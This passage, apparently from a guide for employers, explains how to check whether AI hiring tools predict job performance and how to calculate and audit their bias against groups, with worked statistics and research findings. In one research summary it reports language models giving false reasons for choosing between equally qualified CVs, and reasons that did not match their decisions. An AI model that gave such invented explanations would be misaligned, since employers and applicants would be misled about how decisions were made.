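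The two common kinds of criterion study are predictive and concurrent. In a predictive study, applicants take the test, the employer hires without looking at the scores, and months later it compares the scores with how the people it hired performed. In a concurrent study, current staff take the test and the employer compares their scores with performance data it already has. This is quicker, but current staff have much less reason than applicants to present themselves in the best light. Both methods also depend on a sound measure of performance, and managers' ratings can be biased.

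The usual result is a correlation, *r*, between scores and later performance. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two have no straight-line relationship and 1 means they rise together in a perfect straight line. Hiring tests fall far short of 1, but a modest correlation can still be valuable. If *r* is 0.3 and a company hires the top tenth of a large pool, whose scores average 1.75 standard deviations above the pool's mean, its new staff will perform on average about half a standard deviation (0.3 × 1.75) better than people picked at random.

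### Why the correlation looks smaller among people already hired

Most employers see the job performance only of the people they hired, which makes a useful test look worse than it is. For example, suppose the call centre hires ten applicants without looking at their test scores, and a year later counts how many problems each solves per hour.

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
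|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

The correlation across all ten is 0.62. If the company had used the test and hired only the five people who scored 6 or more, it would have no performance data on the others, and the correlation among the five would be 0.26. The test would still have worked well, since those five solve 7.4 problems an hour on average, compared with 5.5 for all ten.

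The correlation falls because the people hired have similar scores, while everything else that affects their work varies about as much as before. Psychologists call this range restriction, and they have a standard correction for it:

corrected *r* = *rU* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

*U* is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. In the example it is 2.87 ÷ 1.41, or about 2.03, and the corrected correlation is 0.48. This is closer to 0.62 but still well below it, because the correction is rough with so few people. The correction also assumes that the employer chose people by their scores and that score and performance are linearly related.

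A vendor can therefore have good reasons for quoting a corrected figure, but it should also give the uncorrected one and explain how it estimated the spread of applicants' scores. The size of the correction matters. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter combined decades of research and put the validity of general cognitive ability tests at 0.51. According to alextwatson's *Psychometric Testing in Hiring*, vendors built their sales materials around that review. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had over-corrected for range restriction, and lowered the estimate to 0.31.

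Small samples also make results imprecise. If a vendor finds a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and job performance among 50 employees, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.53, so the test could be nearly worthless or better than almost any other on the market.

### What SIOP recommends for AI-based assessments

In January 2023, the psychologists' society SIOP published recommendations that hold AI-based assessments to the same standards as any other test. Scores should accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome, and a person who takes the assessment again should get a similar score. The content and scoring should relate clearly to the job, and the scores should be fair and unbiased. The developer should document each step and decision so that someone else can check the work.

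A tool whose score changes when nothing about the applicant has changed cannot predict job performance well. Consistency is easy to overlook, but it is the simplest of these requirements to test, since the buyer only has to submit the same material twice.

Raghavan and colleagues explain that SIOP's principles for selection tests focus on predictive bias, where a test systematically predicts better or worse performance for a group than its members go on to achieve. Unlike most bias tests, the principles do not require equal results for every group. An employer can't check for predictive bias without performance data, so a vendor that has never validated its tool has not met SIOP's standard of fairness, whatever its selection rates.

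SIOP can't make vendors follow any of this. Its influence comes mainly through the psychologists whom vendors and employers hire, and through courts that consider their evidence.

### The dispute over games and personality tests

The UK government warns in its guide that many psychometric tests and games lack scientific validity, whether or not they use AI, and that their results are not reliable, replicable or objective. Vendors point to a growing body of research in which measurements from games and videos correlate with personality traits and job outcomes. In 2019, Raghavan and colleagues accepted this research as some evidence, but noted that vendors rarely released rigorous studies of their own products.

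They also objected to correlations that nobody can explain. If reaction time in a game predicts who will stay in a job, and no psychologist can say why, the pattern may disappear in another year or at another company. A defender of such tools could answer that an employer doesn't need to explain a prediction as long as somebody keeps checking that it is accurate.

*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026), a study of a hiring questionnaire, supports both sides. It used data from a hiring platform in Mexico whose clients recruit warehouse workers, drivers and shop staff. The platform's test has 42 questions on seven traits, including emotional control, rule adherence and collaboration. Each client kept hiring as usual while new workers took the test and the platform recorded who stayed beyond 90 days. The researchers then trained a separate model for each of three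 companies, using 8,119 applications in total.

Each company's model ranked a randomly chosen worker who stayed there above one who left at least 85% of the time, but it did no better than chance at the other two companies. Some traits that raised the predicted chance of staying at one company lowered it at another, and the relationship between a trait and staying often changed direction between low and high scores. So a vendor could truthfully say that its test predicts retention very well for a coffee chain, and the same test could fail to predict it for a clothing chain.

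There are reasons to be cautious about the 85%, which is high for a questionnaire of this kind. The workers already had jobs when they answered, whereas later applicants would know that their answers could affect whether they were hired. A worker can also stay for 90 days without doing the job well. But the result at other companies is a serious problem for any vendor that offers one client's results to the next as evidence.

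Some vendors infer personality from the words candidates use in interviews. SHRM's *Employers Fear Using AI Candidate Assessments* describes one of them, Talent Select AI, whose director of product cites a validation study with 66,000 participants. A buyer should ask what the study compared the scores with. If it compared them with a personality questionnaire, it provides no direct evidence about job performance, however many people took part. The method may also be inconsistent. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated interviews with 685 people and found that repeated scores did not agree well enough.

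### What vendors publish about their tools

In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues carried out the first systematic review of vendors' evidence, searching the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic tests for screening applicants. They read every page, downloaded the white papers and watched the webinars. Fifteen of the companies mentioned bias, and seven made specific statements about legal compliance or adverse impact. Most did not make clear whether they validated their models. Only Good & Co. published fairly rigorous studies, and these covered its personality test but not the algorithm that recommended people for "culture fit". The review measures disclosure rather than quality, because the researchers could not see what vendors did privately.

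American law helps explain the imbalance. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer has to validate a test only if it has an adverse impact. If a vendor adjusts its model until groups pass at similar rates, its client no longer has that legal reason to ask for validation, and checking whether the tool works becomes a business decision.

There is now more public information, but much of it still comes from the vendors. *The Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index* (Simpson and Sloane, 2025) presents a public database of more than 100 recruiting products, which buyers can use to compare what each one automates and how clearly its maker explains it. The entries come from marketing materials, with context added from over 100 interviews, so the database doesn't test the vendors' claims. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, concludes that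 no single kind of public evidence establishes that these systems improve hiring, partly because companies choose which results to promote and don't publish the totals behind their percentages.

*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes a formal complaint in which the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, alleges that the assessment company Aon deceived customers by marketing its tests as "bias-free" and "fair". This is an allegation, not a finding.

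The CHRO Association's *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors*, written for heads of HR, says that organisations often lack the expertise to vet these tools, and trust vendors or copy other companies. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, objects to leaving so much to the companies that use AI, since they often have fewer resources than developers and are not best placed to spot the risks. That is a fair criticism of a policy that relies on guides for buyers. For now, though, anyone else is unlikely to ask for evidence if the buyer doesn't.

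### Whether language models can screen CVs

Researchers have mostly tested whether general-purpose language models can identify the better of two CVs, which is easier than predicting job performance.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used language models to write a CV for each of 186 real job descriptions, meeting every requirement. They then made better and worse versions by adding or removing one, two or three qualifications. Nine models had to choose the better CV or decline to choose. When the CVs differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were right 98% or 99% of the time. When they differed by one, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the CVs, and GPT-5 83% or 90%. The cheaper GPT-4o mini was right only 50% or 59% of the time.

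Most of the errors were refusals to choose, which do little harm if a person then reads both CVs. But a tool that ranks 2,000 applications usually has to put them all in order. When two candidates were equally qualified, most of the models chose one of them in more than 10% of cases, and sometimes gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs looked alike. On real CVs from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. Newer and larger models generally did better in this study, and developers have released stronger ones since, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

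A good model can still screen applicants poorly if the employer asks for its judgments in the wrong format. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job and asked for judgments in six formats. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions. When the models compared two CVs, the order of the CVs affected which one they chose. The reasons the models gave often did not match their decisions, which matters to employers that plan to pass those reasons on to applicants. The researchers found little or no bias linked to candidates' names.

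A more consistent screening tool can also be less accurate. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) compared screeners on CVs that changed in presentation but not in the abilities they described. Two simple word-matching methods changed their decisions only 4% and 5% of the time, but were worse at recognising the stronger candidate than language models that changed their decisions more often.

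None of these researchers measured how candidates performed once hired. They tested the tools against rankings they constructed themselves, while other studies use the opinions of human raters. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, by Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, compares GPT-4's ratings of 736 real CVs with people's ratings. Even a model that reads CVs perfectly can predict job performance only as well as the CVs themselves do, and applicants now use language models to write them.

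### Questions for a vendor, and answers that should stop a purchase

Most of the evidence above turns into questions that an HR manager can ask without any training in statistics.

| Question | A good answer | An answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| What does the score predict? | A named outcome, such as problems solved per hour after six months | "Fit", "potential" or "quality", with no measure behind it |
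| How strongly, and for how many people? | The correlation before and after correction, the sample size, and results for people whose data did not go into building the model | The number of tests sold, or customer satisfaction |
| Where did you test it? | At several employers with similar jobs, with results for each | One famous client in another industry |
| If we submit the same applicant twice, do we get the same score? | Figures from a repeat test, and notice whenever the model or its instructions change | Nobody has checked |
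| Why should these measurements relate to our job? | A study of the job, and a reason for each thing the tool measures | "The algorithm is proprietary" |
| What happens to disabled applicants? | Results from trials with disabled people, known limits and another route | "The tool is fully compliant" |
| What are the results by group for each job? | Separate figures for each position | A single average for all clients |
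| Can we test it ourselves first? | Yes, on our own applications | No |

The question about each position matters because an average can hide large differences between jobs. Pymetrics' own analysis, which pooled employers and positions, found no disparity large enough to attract legal scrutiny. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of them.

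ERE's *What Happens to AI Hiring When the Uniform Guidelines Disappear*, an article for recruiters, advises employers to run their own validation study even when the vendor's evidence is strong, and to avoid vendors that can't explain how they validated their tools. A company that hires 300 call-centre staff a year can run such a study, but one that hires six accountants a year would wait decades for enough data, and may do better to give candidates a sample of real accounting work and mark it by hand.

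Any employer can run a cheaper check on a CV ranker, using the applications for a vacancy it has already filled. It runs them through the tool twice, then again with the layout changed or the CVs in a different order, and counts how many people move in or out of the top 50. It also gives a recruiter a mix of top-ranked CVs and 50 picked at random from those ranked too low for anyone to read, with the ranks removed. If the recruiter would interview the same share of the low-ranked CVs as of the top-ranked ones, the ranking isn't helping.

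A new vendor may have no performance data yet. The employer can still consider the tool if there is time to run it alongside the usual process and collect that data, and if nobody sees the scores when deciding whom to hire.

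## Calculating whether a tool disadvantages a group

Even when an employer has good evidence that a tool predicts job performance, the tool may recommend one group far less often than another. Checking for this mostly involves counting how many applicants from each group the tool recommends. For every applicant, the employer needs to know which job they applied for, whether the tool recommended them and which group they belong to. Most employers already know the first two, but have only patchy records of ethnicity, age or disability.

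### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the group the tool recommends most often:

selection rate = number recommended ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Suppose a bank uses a tool to screen applicants for a finance job. The tool recommends 300 of 500 white applicants (60%) and 80 of 200 Black applicants (40%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8. The tool would have had to recommend at least 96 Black applicants to meet that minimum.

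A gap can also arise by chance, especially when few people apply. The usual check is a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap with the size of gap that luck alone would normally produce:

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. In the finance job, *p* is 380 ÷ 700, or 0.543, and z is −4.8. The minus sign means only that the first group had the lower rate. If the tool treated the groups alike, z would be more than 1.96 from zero about one time in 20, and more than 4.8 from zero less than one time in 100,000.

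Bommasani and colleagues, following the EEOC's guidance, count a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96 in absolute value. The first condition rules out small differences, and the second rules out differences that could easily be due to chance. If a tool recommended 5,200 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women, z would be 2.8 because the groups are so large, but the ratio would be 0.96, and few people would call that a serious disadvantage. If it recommended 25 of 50 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.6, but z would be only 1.2. Recommending one more Black applicant would raise the ratio to 0.8, which is no longer below the threshold.

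A failed test does not prove that an employer has broken the law, since the employer may be able to show that the score relates to the job. Passing does not rule out a violation either, because the Uniform Guidelines allow smaller gaps to count when they are statistically significant. The Guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In October 2026, the EEOC asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would not change Title VII, so the calculation will remain useful.

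### Why each job needs its own test

Suppose the bank also uses the same vendor to screen applicants for a warehouse job, and that tool recommends more of the Black applicants. The table gives the absolute value of z.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 | 4.8 |
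| Warehouse | 250 of 500 (50%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.83 | 2.7 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | 0.95 | 1.1 |

A vendor that pooled the two jobs could truthfully report a ratio of 0.95 and no significant difference, even though the tool recommended Black applicants for the finance job at two-thirds of the rate for white applicants. This example extends one in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, which summarizes research by Bommasani and colleagues.

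Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of applicants for job A and 20% of applicants for job B, regardless of race. If 400 white and 100 Black people apply for A, and 100 white and 400 Black people apply for B, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio is 0.47, although the tool recommended both groups at the same rate within each job. The employer might want to ask why so few Black people applied for job A, but changing the tool would not help.

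### Applicants who leave the ethnicity question blank

Employers usually rely on applicants to state their ethnicity, and many applicants don't. If a tool recommends 300 of 500 white applicants and 90 of the 180 applicants who said they were Black, the ratio of the two rates is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83, which passes the 0.8 threshold. But if 20 rejected applicants who left the question blank were also Black, the true rate for Black applicants is 90 of 200, the ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails. Eight such applicants would be enough to bring the ratio below 0.8.

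The employer can't find out the ethnicity of rejected applicants who have none recorded, but it can test how much the result depends on them. It recalculates the ratio twice, first assuming that all of these applicants belonged to the disadvantaged group, then assuming that none did. If both ratios fall on the same side of 0.8, the missing data don't matter much. Otherwise, the employer should report the range.

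Some employers and vendors might prefer to guess missing ethnicity data from names or photographs. Random errors in the guesses tend to hide a disparity, because each group's figures then include people from the other. Suppose software mislabels one in five people in each group of applicants for the finance job. Of the 260 people it labels Black, 100 are white. The tool recommended 124 of those 260 people (48%) and 256 of the 440 labelled white (58%). The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, so a tool that fails badly appears to pass. In the UK, the guesses are also likely to count as special category data, which employers need a specific legal ground to use. Asking applicants directly, and telling them that nobody involved in the decision will see their answers, is slower but gives better data.

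### Small groups, combined groups and many jobs at once

A group of ten applicants is too small for a firm conclusion, as the example of three recommendations out of ten showed. An employer can wait and combine several rounds of hiring for the same job, provided the tool hasn't changed in between. For small numbers, statisticians also replace the z-test with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly instead of approximating it.

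New York City's rules let an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that this removes groups such as Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, whom the law was supposed to protect. Both work for Eticas, a company that sells bias audits, but the objection holds up. A minimum percentage handles small samples poorly, because it could exclude a group with about 80,000 of 4.2 million applications (1.9%) but keep one with six of 300 (2%). A minimum number of people makes more sense, and Bommasani and colleagues used 30 applicants who had stated their race.

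Testing sex and ethnicity separately can miss a disadvantage to a group defined by both. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool recommends 55 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. It recommends 57.5% of men and 50% of women, a ratio of 0.87, and the figures for white and Black applicants are the same. Both comparisons pass, but the ratio for Black women against the groups with the highest rate is 0.67, with a z of 2.8. Splitting the data this way makes each group smaller, so an employer may need to collect results for longer.

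Testing many jobs creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If an employer tests 100 jobs and the tool treats everyone alike, about five will still have a z beyond 1.96 by chance. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each job's result has to be significant at 0.05%. This prevents nearly all false alarms but misses many real disparities. Bommasani and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs to about 5%.

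### What happened in 4.2 million applications

The pymetrics records show how much these choices matter. Bommasani and colleagues pooled all 4.2 million applications to 156 employers and found that the tool had recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was the lowest, at about 0.90, so every group passed, as in the vendor's own analysis.

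The researchers then tested each position separately. Of the 1,746 positions in the records, only 772 had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Of these, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact, or 82 (10.6%) after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction reduced the count for Asian applicants from 75 to 47 of 883 positions, and for Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6 of 748. Four positions disadvantaged white applicants. Adverse impact by sex was much less common, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

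Black applicants sent 25.9% of their applications to the 82 positions, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. (Stanford HAI's summary gives 26% as the share of applicants, but the paper's figure is for applications.) If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the failing positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. The share was higher when the data were split by sex as well as race, with 51% of Black women applying to at least one position that disadvantaged Black women. Part of this increase probably comes from the method, since the highest rate among eight small groups will usually be higher than the highest among four larger ones.

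Averaging the results within each type of occupation still hid failures in individual positions. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average for Black applicants was 0.81, yet one position in six failed even after correction.

Pymetrics tries to remove disparities from each model before clients use it, and researchers it funded checked seven models and confirmed that the training process did this. But a model that passes on the vendor's test data can presumably still fail on the applicants for a particular job, because they are a different mix of people. Employers should therefore repeat the calculation on their own applicants, however good the vendor's figures are.

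The data are limited to one vendor, whose games work differently from a CV ranker, and end in December 2022, before employers could easily use large language models for screening. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not infer the race of the rest, and had no names to infer it from. They expect they undercounted adverse impact, since they had to leave out positions with too few answers. That seems right for the number of positions, but if the people who answered differed from those who didn't, the ratios could be wrong in either direction. The researchers also applied an American standard to a worldwide pool. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London.

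The researchers also could not tell from the records whether the disparities were justified, or whether pymetrics could have built models that worked as well with smaller disparities, because nobody outside the vendor and its clients knows how well the recommended applicants performed.

### People whom the tool rejects everywhere

Impact ratios compare groups, so an employer can't tell from them whether the same people keep being rejected. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison using each position's actual rejection rate and found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. They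 estimate from a simulation that an applicant would have to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

They attribute the excess to employers sharing a vendor. As a check, they looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that did not all use the same tool. There, the number of invented applicants whom every company rejected matched what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems, because the invented CVs were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a poorly qualified person may fail at several employers even if each uses its own test. Since the pymetrics data don't measure applicants' ability, the researchers can't separate the vendor's effect from such differences.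 The vendor's effect is certain where two employers use an identical model, but few people in the data applied to such a pair.

### Tools that give a score instead of a yes or no

A tool that scores or ranks applicants has no selection rate until someone chooses a cutoff. New York City uses the median, the score that half of all applicants exceed. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides each share by the highest group's share. The city first proposed comparing the groups' average scores but dropped the idea.

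Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that this ratio can be exactly 1 even when the groups' scores are distributed very differently. In one of their examples, both groups have the same median, but one group's scores are bunched around it and the other's are spread out. In another, one group scores near 50 while the other splits between about 20 and 80. In the last, the lower halves of the two groups match, but the upper half scores around 70 in one group and around 80 in the other.

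The effect is greatest when an employer takes only a few people from the top. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the CV ranker's user reads only the top 50 applications. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 8 for men and 12 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the New York ratio is 1. But the top 50 would contain about 45 women and 5 men, a ratio of 0.12.

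Filippi and colleagues also examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had built ten models and recommended anyone who scored 50 or more out of 100. They tested each model by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. The median test and the company's actual threshold gave the same result in 16. In three others, the model passed the median test but failed at the actual threshold. For people of two or more ethnicities, for example, one model's ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the threshold. In the remaining case, the model failed the median test but passed at the threshold. One of the first three disagreements was tiny (0.80 against 0.79), so the practical difference was modest at a company whose threshold was close to the middle.

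Filippi and colleagues, who work for the AI auditing company Holistic AI, propose two replacements: the average impact ratio across every possible threshold, and the share of thresholds at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both describe a tool more fully when its users choose their own thresholds. But an employer that knows its threshold doesn't need either, as they accept. It should calculate the ordinary impact ratio at that threshold. If recruiters read the top 50 candidates, each group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who are in the top 50.

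### Changing only the name on a CV

If a tool recommends fewer people from one group, the cause may be the tool or a real difference in the applicants' qualifications. A counterfactual test tries to isolate the tool's effect. The tester changes only the details in an application that indicate someone's sex or ethnicity, then checks whether the result changes. Social scientists have long tested human recruiters similarly, by sending them matched applications.

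In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) first had a language model rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. Women were more likely than men to get a 5, as were Black and Hispanic applicants compared with white applicants. But if the employer accepted everyone rated at least 4, white applicants did better than Black and Hispanic applicants, and men and women were nearly equal. At a threshold of 3, there was almost no gap. These results couldn't establish whether the model was biased, because the groups may have differed in experience. The researchers therefore made eight versions of each application, using names and pronouns for a man and a woman of each of four ethnicities. Across eight models, the female versions scored moderately higher than the male ones, and the versions with Black,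 Hispanic and Asian names generally scored higher than those with white names.

A larger test suggests that the direction of the bias has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level vacancies. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often, roughly the gap researchers have found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most of the later models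 favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

Whether a gap of three percentage points fails the four-fifths rule depends on the selection rates. If a model recommends 50% of one group and 47% of the other, the ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold, but with 10% and 7% it is 0.70, which is below it. Gao and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and allowed only one-word answers, and most employers would not use the models that way.

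Giving the models a different task can reverse the result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and had five language models estimate a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. GPT-4o mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 more for the men's versions. That model dates from 2024, and Gao and colleagues found no model from that period that favoured men for interviews.

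Part of the gap that Keita and colleagues found came from their wording, because the male versions also contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical wording, the name, title and pronouns alone still raised men's estimates in four of eight cases, and accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap where the effect was detectable. An employer that uses a model both to shortlist people and to suggest their pay should test both outputs. It should run these tests with its own instructions and model version, because the published results vary so much with each.

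Passing a counterfactual test gives only limited reassurance, because a model that never sees names will pass any test that changes only names but may still mark people down for something correlated with their group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict people's race and sex quite accurately from what was left. An employer needs the impact ratio to see whether a group loses out, and the counterfactual test to see whether the tool treats otherwise identical applicants differently because of their identity.

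### Following candidates through a whole hiring process

Both kinds of test usually cover a single tool, but a candidate has to get through several steps. If a group's impact ratio is 0.9 at each of three steps, every step passes, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited such a process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and a member of staff turns it into search terms and filters for TalentClue, a commercial platform. The platform returns matching profiles, the staff member chooses a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. The audit divided the process into seven stages and covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

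Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. For shortlisting, Galdón-Clavell uses a benchmark of 0.8 for the ratio of women's rate to men's, since neither EU nor Spanish law sets a number. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. There was no real gap for jobs paying less than €15,000. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs and above 1 for part-time ones. Among people aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

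The agency could not have found the cause even if it had seen these figures. TalentClue would not disclose how it matches and ranks people. Staff could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so, which search terms they used or whom the search left out. The data contained no one aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether the agency had excluded them or someone had removed them from the dataset.

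The audit shows that results can differ a good deal between stages and kinds of job, but it doesn't show that anyone discriminated. It had no data on skills or experience, so some of the gaps may reflect qualifications, and 24% of records did not state the candidate's sex. The agency also doesn't systematically collect employers' final decisions, so the equal hiring figures come from its weakest data. Galdón-Clavell, who founded Eticas and so has an interest in more auditing, concludes that a test of the tool's overall results would have missed the problem. That may be overstated, because the gap in shortlisting was visible without any breakdown by pay or age. The shortlisting gap fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 by 2022, which is a good reason not to rely on a single year's test.

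### What to do after a failed test

The employer should first rule out mistakes in its data, such as duplicate applications or people counted under the wrong job. It then has to find what causes the gap, for example by having the vendor rerun the model, leaving out one feature at a time.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes a way to find the individuals affected. The software takes the features that stand in for someone's sex, race or age, replaces their values with those of the favoured group, scores the person again and flags anyone whose result changes. Barach tested the method on US census data about income, not on hiring data. Reviewing 5% of decisions in this way found 55% of the people whom those features had harmed. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio but did not close the gap between groups, because features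 that looked like ordinary qualifications also differed between them.

Once the employer knows the cause, it can look for a version of the tool that predicts performance about as well with a smaller gap. Suppose the call centre compares three options on the same group of staff:

| Option | Correlation with problems solved per hour | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current test | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Same test without the typing-speed score | 0.29 | 0.84 |
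| Simulated call, marked by trained staff | 0.33 | 0.88 |

Removing typing speed has almost no downside, and the simulated call is better on both measures but takes up staff time. An employer that refuses to adopt an alternative like these could lose a Title VII case, although how good the alternative has to be is in dispute. The legal blog Religion Clause (2026) quotes a Justice Department opinion from June that requires the alternative to be "equally effective". On a strict reading, the employer could defend the current test because 0.30 is higher than 0.29. A difference that small means nothing unless thousands of employees took part, so an employer that relied on it would have a weak argument on the facts.

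An employer could also lower the threshold for everyone. If the bank lowered it until the tool recommended 400 of the 500 white applicants and 130 of the 200 Black applicants, the ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.81. Recruiters would have 530 applications to read instead of 380. This usually works, since the ratio must reach 1 when everybody passes, but the tool would save the employer less time.

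Title VII forbids lowering the threshold for Black applicants alone until 120 of the 200 pass. Congress added the ban in 1991 in response to race norming, a practice in which state employment offices compared applicants' scores on a federal aptitude test only with those of people from the same racial group. A white and a Black applicant with the same percentile could therefore have quite different raw scores.

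The ban also applies when separate thresholds would be more accurate. If a test underestimates women, a woman who scores 45 may do the job as well as a man who scores 50, so a threshold of 50 for both will reject some women who would have performed better than some of the men it accepts. The employer's lawful remedy is to fix or replace the test. Giving any group an advantage has also become riskier since the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action in June 2026. The law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to review every programme that gives an advantage based on a protected characteristic.

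Changing the model before anyone takes the test is legally safer, though the law is not entirely settled. A vendor such as pymetrics compares groups while it builds a model, adjusts the model and then applies one threshold to everybody. No applicant's score depends directly on race or sex, but the vendor has still taken group results into account, and a court might object to a model chosen purely to balance the numbers. Evidence that the chosen version predicts performance at least as well would help answer that objection. Employers have less freedom once applicants have their results. In *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot discard results because of race without a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The best time to compare versions is therefore during a trial in which the scores affect nobody.

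If no alternative works, the employer can either stop using the tool or keep it and rely on evidence that its scores relate to the job. An employer that switches to a new version should run the same calculation on the first few hundred live applicants for each job, since pymetrics had adjusted its models in advance and 82 positions still failed.

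## Commissioning and publishing an independent bias audit

An employer that calculates its own impact ratios can choose which data to include and keep the results to itself. An independent audit with a public report should make both harder. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, sets out a procedure that employers elsewhere can copy or improve on.

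### Choosing an auditor and supplying the data

The company with six offices needs an audit before it uses its CV ranker to fill jobs in Manhattan. The vendor can commission one and share it with its clients, but each employer is responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

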